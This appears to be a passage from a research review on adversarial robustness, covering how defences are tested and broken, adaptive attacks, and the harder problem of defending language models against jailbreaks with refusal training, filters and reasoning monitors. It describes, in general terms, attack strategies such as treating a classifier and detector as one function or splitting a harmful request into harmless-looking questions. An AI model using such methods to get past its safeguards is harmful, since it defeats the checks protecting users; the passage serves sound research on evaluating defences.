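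Geometry did contribute to the successful methods, which all try to increase a local quantity, such as the distance to the boundary or the share of a picture's noisy copies that get the same label. A training method can tolerate a partly wrong theory about such a quantity because it keeps measuring the effect on the network. Detectors and voting schemes instead rely on a description of adversarial examples that must be true of every picture the attacker can produce, so a single kind of exception is enough to defeat them.

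Studying how the boundary moves during training can reveal faults that robust accuracy alone does not show. Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the boundary towards some of the most vulnerable pictures. So far, correcting this fault has improved results much less than adding data and computation has, and nobody has shown how much of the remaining error the fault causes.

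## Researchers' proposals for improving the record

Most proposals for faster progress concern how researchers test defences and which problems they choose. Proposals about decision regions are rarer and usually take up a sentence or two at the end of a paper. Both kinds are expert judgement, since nobody has shown by experiment that following them leads to better defences.

### Guidance on testing

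*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, whose nine authors include Carlini, Goodfellow and Mądry, sets out how to test a defence. Its main requirement is that designers try as hard as they can to break their own defence once they have finished it. They should assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. They may keep a detail secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each picture.

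Most of the specific recommendations match a failure found in the audits:

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Check that more steps and larger changes never make an attack less successful | Masked gradients that leave the attack stuck |
| Also run attacks that use no gradients or that come from another network | Thermometer encoding, which did worse against examples made for another network |
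| Adapt the attack's loss to the whole defence | The per-class detectors, whose designers tried to fool every wrong class at once |
| Average over random choices, after checking that the attack works with the choices fixed | Random resizing and padding |
| Test the attack on a network built to be weak | The attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, which often missed adversarial examples known to exist |
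| Release the code and the trained network | Seven of the ten detectors audited in 2017, which came without code |

Two of the checks rely on simple arithmetic. An attacker who may change each pixel by half the full range can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so accuracy at that limit cannot beat guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If a defence still scores 30%, the attack used to test it was too weak. The other check is to count a picture as a success only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each cause errors on 40 of 100 pictures, each alone suggests a robust accuracy of 60%, but the correct figure is 20% if the errors are on different pictures.

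The guide warns against using its checklist mechanically. A defence could pass every item and still be useless, and adversarial training does not pass them all even though it is one of the strongest defences known.

### How far researchers follow it

By 2020 researchers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen that they chose. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says this higher standard has greatly reduced the number of poor defences that attract attention, but gives no count. Companies now use adaptive attacks too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its language models, reports that adaptive attacks generally succeeded more often than standard ones, and recommends using them routinely in evaluations.

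Many papers come with code, but the code often doesn't run. *SoK* (2025) surveys defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, and finds that about 80% of the papers provide code. Carlini and colleagues tried papers with public code and got working defences from only 22% of them. When the code doesn't work, researchers have to rebuild the defence, which is slow. In their 2018 audit, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing defences as testing them.

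Independent re-testing is the proposal that researchers follow least. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reported in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts even less re-testing of language models, because attacking them takes so many resources that many researchers will lack the means or the incentive.

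Language-model agents may make audits less work. A conference could have an agent attack every submitted defence before accepting the paper. This suggestion is inferred from Carlini and colleagues' benchmark; they did not propose it themselves. Surviving the attack would be only weak evidence that a defence works, because the agents failed to break many weak defences in 2025, but a successful attack would reveal the failure before the paper was accepted.

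More careful testing might also show that some rejected ideas work. Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial training, and later a fast version of it, came from revisiting ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

### Harder problems in language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has moved on to harder problems without solving the easy one. The other two members of the team are Carlini and Tramèr, who carried out several of the audits. They call robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem, observe that it remains largely unsolved after a decade, and warn that another decade of work on language models may bring no meaningful progress. Their case rests on a series of contrasts:

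| | Small changes to pictures | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | A wrong label | A harmful output, which is a matter of judgement |
| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by up to 8/255 | Any part of the prompt, and sometimes the model's weights |
| How to find strong attacks | Follow the gradient | Often by human ingenuity, because gradients work poorly on text |
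| Basis for defences | A defined set of changes to train against or prove safe | Known attacks, filters and other ad hoc methods |
| How to score a defence | Accuracy on a fixed test set | Often another language model's verdict on harm, plus some measure of usefulness |
| Repeating a result | Public networks that stay the same | Often private systems that companies update without notice |

Using a language model to judge whether answers are harmful can bias a defence's score. If the defence filters outputs with a model much like the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look almost perfect. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, so evaluations also need to measure usefulness, which is just as hard.

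Rando and colleagues examine six areas of research, and "unlearning" shows the change most clearly. The term used to mean removing one training example, so that nobody could distinguish the model from one trained without it. Exact methods exist for this. Researchers now try to remove whole subjects, such as the content of the Harry Potter books. No list of training examples defines such a subject, because a model can also learn the plot from reviews and encyclopaedia articles.

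Some researchers propose that each paper state which of two aims it has. One is to expose real security weaknesses, where they accept a vague definition of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. The other is scientific understanding, which they think requires narrow, formal problems, such as defending against pixel changes within a set limit. They argue that a field unable to solve these problems is unlikely to solve broader ones. This is plausible but not certain, because a deployed system can have protections that the rules of the formal problem exclude.

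### Decision regions when the output is text

Rando and colleagues do not discuss decision regions, but their argument implies that the concept is much harder to apply to language models. An image classifier's own scores define its regions. For a language model, let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an answer that the model draws at random, and let $J(y)$ be 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. One could then define a harmful region as

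$$H = \{x : \Pr[J(y) = 1 \mid x] > t\}$$

for some threshold $t$. A stricter judge enlarges this region without any change to the model. The threshold also matters. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 200 attempts lies outside the region if $t$ is one half, yet an attacker who sends it 200 times has a 63% chance of getting such an answer.

Distance is also harder to define for prompts than for pictures. One picture can blend gradually into another, so a line between two differently labelled pictures has to cross a boundary. There is no prompt halfway between two prompts, and a tiny edit such as adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Researchers could measure distances between the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but most points in that space don't correspond to any text an attacker could type.

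The defender's goal also differs between image classification and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. An image classifier needs a region for cats, with its boundary in the right place, because some pictures do show cats. A defender against jailbreaks ideally wants the harmful region to be empty, so that no prompt produces harmful output.

### Objections and contrary evidence

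Some researchers conclude that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so judging each answer separately may not be enough. They also compare recent methods for finding harmful directions in a model's internal activity to the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke.

Another objection is that the limits on pixel changes were always artificial, and that researchers are finally working on real security. Rando and colleagues mostly agree, and accept real security as a good reason for research. They are more critical of the view that several layers of protection can make failures rare enough. They grant that layers have protected users, but argue that the complexity and secrecy of these systems prevent rigorous testing. Others point out that newer models are harder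 to attack, and Rando and colleagues answer that a model that resists typical attacks may still fail against the worst one.

The strongest evidence that defences have made some progress is a July 2026 test by the research non-profit FAR.AI, which reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of two of four leading models held against every attack it ran. FAR.AI tested all the models under identical conditions, which also partly addresses the complaint that nobody can compare defences. But the result does not establish security against the worst attack, and FAR.AI says it does not certify the models as safe.

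The result probably comes more from added layers of defence than from better decision regions. FAR.AI credits sustained investment in layered defences, and its list of safeguards includes refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Refusal training changes the model's own answers, so it could shrink the region of prompts that get harmful ones. Filters and monitors leave that region unchanged but block access to parts of it. An attack then has to get past every layer at once, and few prompts may do so even if each layer has many weaknesses. If three layers each independently missed a random 10% of attacks, only one in a thousand would get past all three.

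Real attackers, however, do not choose at random. Carlini and Wagner beat a classifier and its detector by treating the pair as a single function, but they had full access to both, which outsiders rarely have with a commercial system. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by running the same attacks with the filters and monitors switched off.

### Measuring more boundaries

Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, takes the lack of any consistently effective defence as a sign that researchers need to understand attacks more deeply. This agrees with Shu and colleagues' argument about unknown regions, but bad testing or too little data could also explain the lack of a defence, so that lack alone doesn't establish the view. The survey was a course project covering work up to 2020, so it carries limited weight as expert opinion. Researchers need to test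 the idea with studies that could prove it wrong.

Measurements of the boundary near real images cover only a few networks and small pictures. Paiton and colleagues propose extending their measurements to many architectures, especially those with non-smooth or random activations. They also suggest looking for links between the boundary's shape and overfitting, which would test Tanay and Griffin's explanation in deep networks. Swaminathan and Akgün propose training classifiers to the same accuracy at several resolutions. Comparing the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments cannot isolate the effect of image size. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values, but the experiments also differ in architecture and classes.

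This report infers that these proposals could be combined into one survey. The 186 robust models that Bunzel compared with undefended ones would be a good place to start. Finding the boundary in 50 directions around each of 100 pictures would take 930,000 searches for all 186 models, and the undefended networks would require more.

The computation required is an obstacle, but bias is a worse one, because vanishing gradients like those Burfitt and colleagues found would make a network's margins seem wider than they are. Including some networks with mathematically proven margins would put a limit on this error.

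Paiton and colleagues concluded that training matters more than architecture. This would be wrong if different architectures, trained in the same way, differed as much as ordinary and adversarially trained copies of one architecture. In the resolution experiment, the number of pixels would no longer be a plausible cause of vulnerability if the change per pixel needed to reach the boundary were the same at every image size.

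### Lowering dimension on purpose

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports only a correlation between robustness and low-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues suggest extending the work to language. They don't propose an experiment to test for a causal link, but their hypothesis suggests one. It could follow Gorton and Lewis, who varied superposition in toy networks and then varied robustness. For dimension, researchers have varied robustness but have not yet varied dimension itself.

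Researchers could regularly repeat Salvatore and colleagues' search from noise during training and penalise a high participation ratio among the pictures it finds. They would then test the trained network with adaptive attacks.

Small batches make the ratio hard to estimate. For $N$ samples that vary evenly in $d$ directions, the estimate is about $Nd/(N+d)$. A batch of 256 pictures of pure noise would score about 236 instead of 3,072, while a batch of the same size that varies evenly in 250 directions would score about 126, so the penalty's signal would be weak. The network could also satisfy the penalty without becoming robust, either by masking its gradients, which makes the search fail, or by becoming less confident on noise, which makes the search travel further.

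A second network, trained only to be unsure about noise, would control for that last possibility. If the penalised network reached a participation ratio near 250, like the most robust networks, but withstood attacks no better than this control, then low dimension would not be enough for robustness. Salvatore and colleagues' main claim is that low dimension is necessary for robustness. Testing that requires adding a penalty on low dimension to adversarial training. A network with 70% robust accuracy and a participation ratio in the thousands would refute the claim, at least for dimension as they measure it.

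### Scoring agreement with people separately

Robust accuracy does not penalise networks for ignoring changes that matter to people. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gives an extreme example, in which a classifier had to distinguish two spheres in 100 dimensions, one ten times as wide as the other. Any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one without changing the classifier's prediction.

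*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a way to measure such failures that Feather and colleagues developed in 2023. They adjusted artificial pictures until a network's internal activity matched its activity on a real picture, then asked people to classify the adjusted pictures. People could still make some sense of pictures matched at early layers, but did little better than guessing on those matched at deep layers. Adversarial training helped more than the other methods the researchers tried, but did not eliminate the gap between people and networks.

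Leaderboards could list each network's agreement with people next to its robust accuracy, an idea inferred from this work and from Reznik and colleagues' study. Each network could have one agreement score on a fixed set of pictures, made without using any network on the leaderboard, and another on pictures matched to its own internal activity. The fixed set needs only one round of human labels for all networks, but developers could train on it. The matched pictures avoid that problem but require new human judgements for every submission.

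A separate score would be unnecessary if it consistently rose with robust accuracy. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two among 17 networks, but they could have missed a moderate one, because in a sample that small a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Predicting which defences will fail

If knowledge of decision regions is useful, it should help to identify a bad defence before anyone breaks it. A study could test this, though this proposal, too, is an inference. The study could use the 51 working implementations of defences that Carlini and colleagues have already collected. One team would measure the geometry of each defence's decision regions and predict how far its accuracy will fall under attack. A second team, without seeing the recorded predictions, would then design an attack for each defence.

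The measurements must not depend on an attack. This rules out the distance to the nearest error as a predictor, because finding it takes an attack, and a successful attack already shows what the measurement was meant to predict. Accuracy on noisy pictures is a fairer choice. So is the boundary's curvature at points between two test pictures, because researchers can locate those points without an attack.

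The main obstacle is that few defences survive. In the three early audits, someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 30 of the 32 defences, or 94%. The predictions therefore have to be about how far accuracy falls under attack, and measuring that well requires a strong attack on each of the 51 defences.

Measuring the geometry of decision regions would add nothing if it were no better for predicting which defences will fail than the existing signs of gradient masking. Ford and colleagues found that several broken defences had not improved accuracy on noisy pictures. This is a promising start, but they already knew which defences had failed, so they were not predicting the failures.
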